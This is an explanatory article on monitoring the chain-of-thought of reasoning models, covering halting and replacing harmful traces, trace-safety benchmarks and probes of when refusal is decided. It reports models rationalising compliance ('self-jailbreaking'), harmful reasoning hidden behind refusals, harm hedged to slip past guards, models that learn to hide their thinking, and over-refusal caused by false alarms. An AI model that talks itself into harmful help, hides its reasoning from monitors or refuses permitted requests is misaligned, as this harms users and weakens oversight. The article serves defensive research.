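# Stopping harmful content in the chain-of-thought of reasoning models: halting, replacement and the detection of degenerate reasoning

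## What is a reasoning trace, and why would anyone intervene in it?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate thinking before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, and the extra thinking brought large gains in mathematics and coding. Researchers call this thinking the reasoning trace, or chain-of-thought, and the reply to the user that follows it the final answer. A trace can contain harmful material even when the final answer is a refusal.

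Some safety methods intervene in the trace while the model is still writing it. A monitor, which may be a classifier, another language model or a set of rules, scores the text as it appears. If the score is bad enough, the software stops the model and replaces what it was writing with a refusal or a safer line of thought. Similar monitors check for traces that have decayed into loops or gibberish.

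### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An ordinary chat model starts its reply immediately after the user's prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how a reasoning model first generates a trace, enclosed in special tokens, by the same procedure it uses for the reply. The model must also generate the end-of-thinking token that closes the trace. Once that token appears, the software treats whatever follows as the final answer.

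Some developers mark the parts differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format with named channels: "analysis" for the trace, "commentary" for calls to outside tools and "final" for the text that users see. Applications use the labels to determine what to display, but the model still computes each token from everything before it, regardless of channel.

Write x for the prompt, z for the trace up to and including the end-of-thinking token, and y for the final answer. Then

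P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

and both factors on the right are themselves products over single tokens. The second factor is the one that matters for intervention. If someone cuts z short, or swaps part of it for other text, the model draws its answer from a different distribution, P(y | x, z′), without any change to its weights.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much a model's decision to refuse depends on its trace, using four open models and 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers for each trace, then scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Holding the trace fixed substantially reduced the spread of the scores in all four models, which would not happen if the prompt alone determined whether the model refuses. For gpt-oss-20b, which refuses most of these prompts anyway, the standard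 deviation given a fixed trace was 0.003, so the outcome is almost certain once the trace exists.

### Harmful trace, harmless answer

The final answer depends strongly but not completely on the trace, so a refusal can follow a harmful trace. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open model with ordinary safety training. When asked for ways to get round a drug test, the model lays out detailed strategies in its trace and then refuses in its final answer. Someone who read only the answer would think the model had handled the request safely.

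TRACE is a benchmark for guardrail models, the classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. Wu and colleagues took 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public collections. The unsafe prompts came from S-Eval and covered nine risk categories and ten styles of attack, while the safe ones came from WildChat, a record of real conversations. The team ran each prompt through Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and "abliterated" versions of both, which had been edited to suppress refusal. After discarding replies that lacked a trace or an answer, they had 5,000 triples of prompt, trace and answer. Three stronger models labelled each part safe or unsafe by majority vote and had to quote the passage behind each label. Humans took over where no quotation matched the text. On a random sample of 1,000, human labels agreed well with the benchmark's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and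 0 is chance).

Traces were unsafe in 46% of the triples and answers in 45%. These totals don't show how often a trace and its answer disagree, because a triple with a harmful trace and a refusal offsets one with a clean trace and a harmful answer. The choice of models also makes the totals harder to interpret, since an abliterated model has little refusal left and its traces and answers tend to be unsafe together.

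Measuring how often a trace and its answer differ in safety requires judging both for each reply. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) did this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, using the harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Trace and answer were both unsafe in 52.1% of replies and both safe in 21.4%. A harmful trace came before a safe answer in 25.2%, while the reverse happened in only 1.3%. More than half of this model's safe answers therefore followed a harmful trace. Qwen3-8B refuses far more often, but the gap between its traces and answers is wider, with 39.0% of traces unsafe compared with 4.8% of answers.

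Other counts are lower, partly because they measure something else. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured how often trace and answer contradicted each other in five models. On StrongREJECT, the rate ranged from 0% for gpt-oss-20b to 26.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On 500 harmful queries from SafeChain, it ranged from 5.8% to 22.4%. But the paper counts a trace as safe if a single sentence in it recognises the harmful intent and acts on it by refusing, stopping or redirecting. A trace can therefore pass even if it sets out half a method before pulling back. The rule is sensible for checking whether reasoning and answer agree, but it doesn't measure what a reader could learn from the trace.

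### Who the trace can harm

Whether harmful content in a trace matters depends on who can see it. Some applications show the trace to the user as the model writes it, so a refusal at the end comes too late to prevent exposure. OpenAI tells developers not to show raw traces to users without filtering, moderation or summarisation, since they can contain language that does not reflect the company's safety policies. The instructions for *ReasoningShield* (2025), a monitor for traces, include a similar warning that the trace may already have exposed harmful content even if the model goes on to refuse.

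People who run open models on their own hardware see the whole trace, unfiltered by any company. Some will come across material they never wanted. Others do want the drug-test advice and can find it by scrolling up past the refusal. A monitor offers little protection against people who want the advice, because whoever controls the hardware can switch it off, and the developer of an open model cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release.

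Software reads traces as well. Yun and colleagues point to downstream agents, which are programs that take one model's output as their input. Traces are also kept in logs, where anyone who later gains access can read them. Much of the evidence about exposed traces concerns private data. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that models working as personal agents frequently put sensitive user data into their traces. An attacker can extract this data, or it can slip into the answer. When the models did more thinking, their answers became more cautious but their traces leaked more. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found a similar problem with records about third parties. Across four model families, between 3% and 49% of complete replies revealed protected information in the trace alone. Switching on thinking reduced the share of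 Qwen3 8B's final answers that leaked records from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked them when the trace was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce the trace-only leaks, which is a reason to look for a control outside the model.

Harmful content in a trace matters more when the model is an agent that uses tools. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports cases in which a sensitive conclusion appears in the trace although the final answer withholds it. Some models, including gpt-oss, can also call tools in the middle of a trace, so an agent may have already acted, for example by sending an email, before it writes a final answer. Refusing in that answer would not undo the action.

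### The case for leaving the trace alone

A company that hides or encrypts its traces might hope that nobody sees them and nothing acts on them, in which case a refusal at the end may be all that safety requires. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that harmful reasoning can even be useful. They compare it with mathematics, where a model can follow a wrong idea, find the error and recover. A model that shuts down at the first alarming word never reaches the innocent reading of a request. So they trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, with two opposed rewards on harmful prompts, one for harmfulness in the trace, capped at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one for safety in the answer. SEAR scored 0.930 out of 1 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts that look suspicious. The same training with a reward for the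 answer alone reached 0.892.

This is a fair argument for the model Kim and Kumar built, but it applies poorly to other models, as their own evidence shows. They scored the traces and answers of four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection. Most traces stayed largely safe, but when a trace turned harmful, the answer tended to be more harmful too. In models like these, a harmful trace can help predict a harmful answer, so there is reason to have a monitor act on it even if no one will read the trace.

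Models can also be trained to produce less harmful traces, as Yun and colleagues do with some success. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the traces of gpt-oss, citing research in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave. Stopping and replacing text during generation does not change the model's weights, so by itself it does not train the model to hide its thinking.

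### Detect, halt, replace, answer or refuse

Suppose that, in the drug-test example, the operator runs a monitor alongside the model. The trace begins by restating the user's request, which is harmless, and the monitor's score stays low. Detection happens a few sentences later, when the trace turns to how one might do it and the score rises above the operator's threshold. A streaming monitor, which scores the text as it is generated, detects this before the trace is finished. A monitor that waits for the end-of-thinking token could detect it too, but only after the model has written out the whole method.

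Next the software halts the model by no longer requesting tokens. This works without any action by the model. The text already written remains, and if the application displays the trace, the user may have read some of it.

The software must then replace the harmful reasoning. The crudest option is to discard the whole trace and print a fixed refusal, with no further output from the model. Alternatively, the software can delete the most recent sentences, back to the point where the trace became harmful, and insert a redirecting phrase, such as a note that the user wants help defeating a safety check and that the reply should not describe methods. The model then resumes its reasoning. The inserted words are part of z′, and the model conditions on them just as it does on words it generated itself.

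The last stage is the answer or refusal. If all goes well, the model continues from the redirecting phrase, produces the end-of-thinking token and declines to help cheat the test, maybe suggesting that the user talk to a doctor. The phrase makes this outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The model may return to methods of cheating, so the monitor has to keep running.

A nurse might instead ask which prescription medicines can cause a false positive on a drug test. The model will list medicines and discuss test results in its trace, and a crude monitor will flag it. A flag on a harmless trace is a false alarm. If the software then prints its fixed refusal, the false alarm leads to an over-refusal, which is the refusal of a request that the model should have answered. If the software uses a redirecting phrase instead, the nurse may still get a proper answer, a little later.

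### What counts as a success or an error

Wu and colleagues measure false alarms as the share of safe texts that a guardrail flags. Of the 18 guardrails they tested, YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on traces, flagging 15.8% of the safe ones and missing 13.7% of the unsafe ones. If one request in a hundred led to an unsafe trace, then out of 10,000 requests it would catch about 86 of the 100 unsafe traces and also stop about 1,560 harmless ones, so roughly 19 in 20 halts would be mistakes. The false alarm rate on everyday traffic may well be lower than on TRACE, which contains many difficult prompts, but when harm is rare, even a much lower rate can produce more mistaken halts than correct ones.

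Over-refusal needs its own test, usually a set of harmless requests that look harmful, such as XSTest. The share of these requests that a model answers is its compliance rate.

The standard measure for attacks is the attack success rate, which *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) defines as the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of all responses. The rate depends on whether "response" includes the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues used an evaluator that is given only the prompt and the final answer. By that standard, the attack in the drug-test example failed, although it succeeded if the trace counts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on StrongREJECT, figures from Yun and colleagues give an attack success rate of 53.4% on answers alone and 78.6% if harm in either the trace or the answer counts.

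The choice can also change which safety method looks better. Yun and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on that same model, including their own, SaLT-DPO:

| Training | Unsafe traces, StrongREJECT | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | Compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 77.3% | 53.4% | 95.6% |
| SafeChain | 64.2% | 36.4% | 96.6% |
| RealSafe | 58.5% | 1.6% | 40.6% |
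| STAR-1 | 33.5% | 2.6% | 65.2% |
| SafeKey | 31.3% | 0.6% | 74.0% |
| SaLT-DPO | 6.7% | 1.0% | 74.4% |

RealSafe's answers are slightly safer than STAR-1's, but its traces are unsafe far more often. It also refuses more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest.

Rates of harmful content are less certain when they include the trace, because automatic judges are less accurate on traces than on answers. Yun and colleagues compared six judges with five human annotators on replies to 100 prompts, and all six did worse on the traces. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and that of OpenAI's Moderation API fell from 70% to 65%. The choice of judge may explain a large discrepancy on WildJailbreak. Using GPT-4o, Yun and colleagues found 67.6% of Qwen3-8B's traces unsafe. Kim and Kumar, using the Moderation API, placed most traces from the smaller Qwen3-4B in the least harmful of their five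 bands.

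## Where in the trace does harmful reasoning begin?

A monitor has to read enough of the trace to judge it, but act before the harmful text gets through. The best moment depends on when the model settles on complying or refusing. Researchers disagree about when that is, partly because they look for different things. Some label the sentences of harmful traces and look for the first that contributes to the harm. Others look for the point after which the final answer hardly ever changes. These points can differ, because a model can write out harmful methods and still be almost certain to refuse at the end.

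### What the sentences of a harmful trace do

In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces by what each sentence contributes to the reasoning. They took only harmful and partly harmful traces from the training data of ReasoningShield. Four open models had written these traces: OpenThinker-7B, QwQ-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its outputs). Eight people labelled 691 sentences to settle the definitions, and their agreement was good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the full set, so nearly all the labels are a language model's judgement.

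There are 16 labels. These ten matter most for a monitor:

| Behaviour | What the sentence does | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Notes a reason to refuse and overrides it | 0.5% |
| Constraint reframing | Recasts the request as fictional, theoretical or educational | 1.2% |
| Performative safety | Adds a warning while going ahead with the harmful content | 1.2% |
| Intent rationalisation | Gives the user a benign motive | 1.4% |
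| Task decomposition | Breaks the harmful task into steps | 14.3% |
| Domain knowledge | Supplies harmful technical detail | 39.2% |
| Challenge engineering | Finds a way round an obstacle to the harmful task | 4.3% |
| Obfuscation | Explains how to avoid getting caught | 3.5% |
| Risk acknowledgement | Notes a danger without deciding what to do | 5.1% |
| Intent assessment | Considers what the user wants, without a conclusion | 13.8% |

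Sentences that disable safeguards or justify complying are rare. Even counting sentences labeled as adopting a persona, they make up about 5% of the text, or fewer than three sentences per trace. Around 60% of the sentences carry out the harmful task.

Kakkar and colleagues found the first sentence in each trace that carries out the task and examined the five sentences before it. Those sentences might contain safety language that the model then drops (an "override"), a sentence that disables safeguards or justifies complying (a "gateway"), or both. In 70% of the traces that reached this point, they contained neither. A gateway appeared in about 25% of traces from the 8-billion-parameter R1 distillation and 16% of those from OpenThinker-7B.

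This does not fit well with the paper's account of harm as developing through suppressed refusals and rationalisations. The five-sentence window may partly explain the mismatch, since traces average 56 sentences and a justification ten sentences earlier would not count. Still, a monitor that reads only a few sentences at a time would usually get no warning. Every trace in the collection is at least partly harmful, so the collection cannot be used to measure how often a model briefly rationalises and then recovers.

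Existing detectors were good at identifying harmful sentences but poor at distinguishing among all 16 labels. Kakkar and colleagues scored them by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages the results across labels, with 1 as a perfect score. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, scored above 0.85 at separating harmful sentences from the rest but only 0.46 to 0.50 on all 16 labels. On the same 16 labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.56 when prompted with examples, and a small Llama model scored 0.64 after training on the benchmark.

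The fine labels are also harder to apply during generation. "This activity is illegal" counts as risk acknowledgement if a refusal follows and as performative safety if instructions follow. Claude could see the whole trace when it chose between these labels, but a streaming monitor has to classify the sentence before the model writes what comes next. When deciding whether to halt, an operator may be able to rely only on the broad distinction.

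### Reading the outcome at the first token

Labels describe what a model writes, but whether it will refuse or comply may be predictable before it writes anything. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on harmful and benign prompts. They sorted the traces by whether the final answer refused or complied, then compared the two groups' hidden states at 100 evenly spaced positions. Hidden states are the lists of numbers in which a model represents the text so far.

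Their measure is a version of the Fisher discriminant ratio:

J(t) = ‖R(t) − C(t)‖² / W(t)

R(t) is the average hidden state at position t over traces that end in refusal, and C(t) is the average over traces that end in compliance. W(t) is the variance of the traces around their own group's average, summed over both groups. A high J means the groups are far apart relative to the scatter within them.

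In all four models, J is high at the first token, falls through the middle of the trace and rises again towards the end, so refusal and compliance are easiest to tell apart at the two ends. The dip doesn't show that a model moves between refusal and compliance mid-trace, because J also falls when traces within a group vary more. They probably do vary more in the middle, where one trace is about chemistry and another about credit cards.

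Ri and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the first token alone. Given one trace that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. A classifier given only the token itself, without the hidden state, did little better than chance. The signal is weak through most of the user's prompt and rises sharply at the last few tokens.

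An outcome can be predictable before it is fixed, so the team also tested whether later reasoning changes it. They cut traces at 20%, 40% and so on, and drew eight answers from each cut trace. They scored disagreement among the answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction that are refusals, so the score is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average score was already below 0.2 at the first cut. This is weaker evidence of a fixed outcome than it looks, because a model could refuse every time at 20% and comply every time at 100% and still score zero at both, if the answers come straight after the cut, as the description suggests.

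In a second test, Ri and colleagues examined swings between refusal-leaning and compliance-leaning sentences, which appeared at least once in 15% to 34% of traces. They sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after. For 71% to 92% of the swings, depending on the model, the refusal rate did not change significantly. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of answers already agreed. When the refusal rate did change significantly, it nearly always moved in the direction the wording suggested.

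Switching reasoning off changed the majority outcome for up to 30% of prompts, so the trace does more than carry out an earlier decision. In three of the models, reasoning mostly led to more compliance, while in gpt-oss-20b it led to more refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which were much less safe on WildJailbreak with reasoning on than off.

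### Prompts that could go either way

An average over all prompts hides the ones for which the trace matters most, so the resampling experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues are more informative. Fixing the trace roughly halved the average standard deviation of compliance scores in two distilled models, including a drop from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In gpt-oss-20b, it started at only 0.045 and fell almost to zero.

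One experiment tested where in the trace the outcome is decided, using 32 prompts each for a distilled Llama model and gpt-oss-20b. On these prompts, different traces led to opposite outcomes, but answers generated from the same trace agreed. The experiment cut each trace after every sentence and had the model generate the rest of the trace and the answer ten times per cut. The variation in outcomes often disappeared after the first sentence in the distilled Llama model, but shrank gradually over the whole trace in gpt-oss-20b.

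A small difference in a trace's opening sentence can determine whether the model complies or refuses. For one prompt about identity theft, traces that began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" had an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 attempts. When the trace began "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", every attempt ended in refusal. The same openings had similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In the published examples, every opening that describes a user or "someone" asking scored 0.07 or less on the Llama model, while most openings in which the model takes up the task as its own scored far higher.

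Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, forced the trace to begin with a safety-related word such as "Safety". This reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 20.1% for the distilled Qwen-7B and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the distilled Llama-8B. So the start of a trace has a causal effect on attack success in these models. Early steps were also decisive in the work on SafeThink and REACT, two methods for redirecting reasoning.

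Ri and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's answers were largely settled after a fifth of the trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw a more gradual change, but on prompts chosen because the outcome was open. Such prompts must be a small minority for this model, since the average spread before the trace is fixed is only 0.045. On the rest, the model would refuse or comply whatever it wrote in the trace. An early check would therefore work for most requests but do worst on the borderline ones, where a monitor is most useful.

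### The late drop in refusal

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* places the decisive moment near the end of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on 256 examples to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to harmless ones, then used it to compute a refusal score at every token. In poorly aligned models, the score rose during a harmful request, stayed high for most of the trace and dropped abruptly at the last few tokens, around the marker that closes the thinking. Better-aligned models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

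This is compatible with the rise in J on the right-hand side of the U, because J measures the distance between two groups, while the refusal score measures the level of a single signal. If the score collapses in traces that end in compliance but holds steady in those that end in refusal, the groups move apart and J rises. The studies also cover largely different models, and Ri and colleagues included relatives of the two models that showed no cliff.

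The two studies disagree about the start of the trace. Ri and colleagues could often predict compliance from the first token, whereas Yin and colleagues' probe detected a strong intention to refuse until just before the trace ended. The training data for Yin and colleagues' probe may explain the difference. All its refusals came from harmful requests and all its compliant answers from harmless ones, so the probe could score well by detecting a harmful subject. Such a probe would give a high refusal score throughout a trace about bombs, whether or not the model was going to refuse. Ri and colleagues avoided this problem by also scoring their probe on harmful and benign prompts separately.

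Yang and colleagues point to a third location, the first generated token. They took directions associated with refusal from ordinary chat models of the same families and measured how strongly the reasoning models' hidden states aligned with them. The alignment dropped sharply at that token in two of the distilled models where Yin and colleagues found the late drop. But most traces from these models begin with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including those that end in refusal, so an early drop alone does not determine whether the model refuses. The two probes are a poor basis for timing a monitor because they place the drop at opposite ends of the same model's trace. Experiments that change the text and count the resulting refusals deserve more weight.

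### How a model argues itself into complying

In some harmful traces, the model first describes the request as dangerous or illegal, then gives a reason to help anyway. Yong and Bach (2026) call this "self-jailbreaking" when the user has not tried to deceive the model. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote that this is a serious crime. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defences, although the prompt did not mention security work, and produced the plan.

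Yong and Bach tested nine open models that had been trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and included three s1.1 models, two R1 distillations and Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Before that training, the underlying models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT prompts; afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers followed a trace with at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. GPT-5 identified these sentences, and its judgments agreed closely with human labels. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the trace had correctly identified the request as harmful.

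Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much higher shares in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. In their tests on WildJailbreak, self-jailbreaking accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed from Qwen3-32B and 93.7% of those from the full DeepSeek-R1. But their definition is broader. In all five models they tested, which included two smaller Qwen3 models and a 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation, more than half of the cases involved the model assuming that a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable. Another 37% to 41% involved a benign reading of the request, which is closer to the credit card example. WildJailbreak also contains prompts written to mislead models, which Yong and Bach's definition excludes. Because of these differences, the two sets of figures can't be averaged into a single rate.

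Yong and Bach tested the effect of the self-jailbreaking sentence in 102 traces from s1.1-7B by having the model rewrite it until it no longer rationalised the request. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 points and lowered one of perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed neither measure by more than 0.2. The rationalisation therefore affects both measures, but this comparison doesn't show how many final answers would have been different, so it doesn't establish that the sentence determines whether the model complies.

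But the same model already leaned strongly towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any excuse. This agrees with the early signal that Ri and colleagues found. Most likely, training for reasoning makes the model more inclined to help, and the excuse then removes its remaining resistance. That would also explain why these traces so often continue despite showing awareness of the harm.

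### Early, throughout or at the end

There is a good case for checking distilled models early, because the opening sentence can decide the outcome and an intervention there comes before much harmful text exists. An early probe has two limitations. First, it predicts whether the model will comply. Operators want the model to comply with some requests, such as the nurse's question about false positives, so the probe needs a separate judgement of whether the request is harmful. Second, it predicts only the final answer. Even when it correctly forecasts a refusal, the trace may first list ways to cheat the test.

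That second limitation is the main reason to keep checking throughout the trace, and the direct entries into harm that Kakkar and colleagues found strengthen the case. It is still unclear what a monitor should respond to. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that passages questioning the request were common before safe answers and nearly absent before unsafe ones. These passages tended to come when the model's next-token predictions were more certain than usual. Kim and colleagues interpret such moments as points where a line of reasoning becomes fixed, and therefore as good times to intervene. The evidence is a modest difference in averages, and Ri and colleagues' resampling suggests that many apparent changes of direction in the reasoning have no effect.

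Rationalisation is not a safe trigger for a halt either. After Yong and Bach added a little safety training to s1.1-7B, about 37% of its safe replies still had self-jailbreaking in the trace. A monitor that stopped the model at the first rationalisation would therefore interrupt many traces that were going to end in refusal. Those halts gain little if the application hides the trace, but they may still be worthwhile if users can read it, because detailed instructions could come next.

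A check at the end is too late to prevent exposure, but it catches failures that don't show in the trace. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a case in which a model's reasoning looked fairly harmless because the prompt presented the request as content for a game, but its answer gave usable harmful recipes. Such cases seem uncommon, judging by the small model that Yun and colleagues tested, but a monitor that stopped reading at the end-of-thinking token would miss all of them.

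It is uncertain how far these findings apply to larger models. Apart from the full DeepSeek-R1 and its 70-billion-parameter distillation, the models these studies examined have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many are distillations. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may copy the form of deliberation without its function, which would make its opening sentence unusually important. Their comparison cannot show whether distillation or size explains the difference, because gpt-oss-20b is both larger and trained differently. An operator who wants to know where in the trace another model settles would do better to repeat the resampling test on that model than to assume the positions reported here apply to it.

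## How does a monitor recognise a harmful reasoning step?

A monitor that checks the trace throughout has to score it in pieces, so its designers must decide what counts as a piece and how to tell harmful pieces from harmless ones. Some monitors score the text, using either a classifier trained for the task or a general language model with a prompt. Others apply a probe to the reasoning model's hidden states.

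### Cutting the trace into steps

Reasoning models don't mark where one step ends and the next begins. In *Reasoning Jury*, which describes a system for finding mistakes in long traces, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) say that most researchers put a boundary at every blank line. But blank lines also occur inside code, algebra and lists, and some models rarely use them. A strong language model can divide a trace into more sensible steps, but its boundaries change from run to run and it may alter the text in the process. Wang and colleagues instead split only at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. The parser in *SFCoT* (2026) extracts separate thoughts and scores each in turn, and other monitors use single sentences or a fixed number of tokens.

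Short steps let a monitor act quickly, but their meaning may depend on the surrounding text, as with the warnings that Kakkar and colleagues could label only by looking at what came next. A paragraph gives more context, but the monitor has to wait for the model to finish it. Token-level guards avoid that wait by scoring each token as the model generates it.

Short steps also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and the software treats a trace as harmful if the monitor flags any step in it. If the errors are independent, the software will treat a harmless trace of 20 steps as harmful about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰).

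### Why guards trained on answers do worse on traces

Guard models such as LlamaGuard and WildGuard learned from questions paired with finished answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, tested five of these guards and OpenAI's Moderation API on 800 answers and 800 traces from commercial models, about half of them unsafe. They scored each tool by F1, which combines two rates. Precision, P, is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful. Recall, R, is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags. Then

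F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A monitor that flags 90 of 100 harmful traces and 30 of 100 harmless ones has a precision of 75% (90/120), a recall of 90% and an F1 of 81.8%. With 1,000 harmless traces instead of 100 and the same error rates, it would flag 300 of them and F1 would fall to 36.7%, so F1 also depends on how rare harmful traces are.

Every tool had a lower F1 on traces than on answers, by 0.2 to 35.2 points, for the three models with published figures (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3). Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the length and structure of traces. Unsafe answers in two standard test sets rarely exceed 500 tokens, while unsafe traces can exceed 3,000. Traces also contain more words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a reversal in the reasoning. When a harmful trace ends in a refusal, the safe conclusion can mislead a tool built for finished answers.

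Length can't fully explain why the tools miss unsafe traces. Four of the six tools did worst on Claude's traces, even though these were short, with a median of 182 tokens. Among Claude traces of 128 tokens or fewer, the tools found only 4% to 36% of the unsafe ones. Li and colleagues found that Claude often framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while keeping details that someone could misuse.

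Of the 18 guards that Wu and colleagues tested, 14 did best on prompts, less well on answers and worst on traces. WildGuard's F1 fell from 69.9% on answers to 59.6% on traces. Two newer guards, PolyGuard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B, lost less than two points each, although their training also focused on prompts and answers. Finding the harmful passage is much harder. When the guards were asked to quote their evidence, even the best one scored only 14.9% on overlap with the annotated passages in traces. This matters for software that is meant to delete the harmful part and keep the rest.

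Older guards improve when they receive the trace in small pieces. Li and colleagues cut 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens and called a trace unsafe if the guard flagged any window. LlamaGuard-4's F1 rose from 50.7% to 76.7%, and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. They report only F1 for this comparison, so the number of extra false alarms is unknown.

### A guard trained on traces

ReasoningShield is a dataset and a pair of guard models that Li and colleagues trained on it. The dataset contains 9,200 query-trace pairs, 7,000 for training and 2,200 for testing, and covers ten risk categories, including violence, cybersecurity and economic harm. The traces come from eight models. Four are the open models whose traces Kakkar and colleagues later labelled, and four are commercial models that appear only in the test set.

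Each trace has one of three safety levels. A safe trace (level 0) poses no risk of misuse. A potentially harmful trace (0.5) hints at a harmful method but lacks the details needed to carry it out, while a harmful trace (1) contains usable instructions. For most comparisons, Li and colleagues count potentially harmful traces as unsafe.

Three language models labelled the training traces by majority vote, and people settled the cases with no majority. Three human experts labelled the test traces without AI help. The team dropped any test trace on which no two experts agreed, which probably raises every monitor's score by removing some of the hardest cases.

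Li and colleagues then trained two small Llama models, with one billion and three billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used about 4,000 traces on which all three labelling models had agreed. The guard learned to write an analysis of the trace, step by step, followed by a verdict. The second stage used about 3,000 traces that had divided the labellers. For each one, the guard received a correct analysis and verdict (A⁺, J⁺) and an incorrect pair (A⁻, J⁻). This method, called direct preference optimisation, minimises

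−log σ( f(A⁺, J⁺) − f(A⁻, J⁻) )

where f is a score for how strongly the guard favours an output and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the guard favours the correct pair more strongly. In a test on the smaller guard, two-stage training gave an F1 of 86.3% on traces, compared with 76.8% for the first method alone on the same amount of data.

| Monitor | F1, traces from open models | F1, traces from commercial models |
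|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8% | 81.4% |
| ReasoningShield-1B | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's prompt | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's prompt | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o with LlamaGuard-3's prompt | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |

On traces from open models, ReasoningShield-3B leads LlamaGuard-4 by 35.6 points and GPT-4o by 15.8. The gap with GPT-4o comes mostly from the instructions. When given ReasoningShield's prompt, GPT-4o comes within 4 points, and Qwen2.5-72B does slightly better than ReasoningShield-3B on commercial traces. LlamaGuard-4 had neither that prompt nor training on the three levels, so its lower score partly reflects a different definition of harm. The stronger result is that ReasoningShield-3B roughly matches Qwen2.5-72B, a general model 24 times its size.

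ReasoningShield-3B correctly classified 98.9% of harmful traces, 81.7% of potentially harmful ones and 89.6% of safe ones. It missed some harm hedged with phrases such as "theoretically speaking" and wrongly flagged some educational discussion of sensitive topics. On 500 reworded traces, it achieved an F1 of 93.2%. All of these traces were risky, so false alarms were impossible and the F1 corresponds to a recall of 87.3%.

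ReasoningShield is slow because it writes an analysis. The larger guard took 5.8 seconds per trace and the smaller one 4.6, compared with 0.2 seconds or less for three older LlamaGuards, which output only a few tokens. Li and colleagues used an unoptimised setup and recommend faster software. But a reasoning model can write a lot in a few seconds, so this design is better suited to checking finished traces than to halting one in progress.

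### Judging the trace or predicting the answer

ReasoningShield judges whether a trace is harmful. Many probes predict whether the final answer will be harmful, which is a different target.

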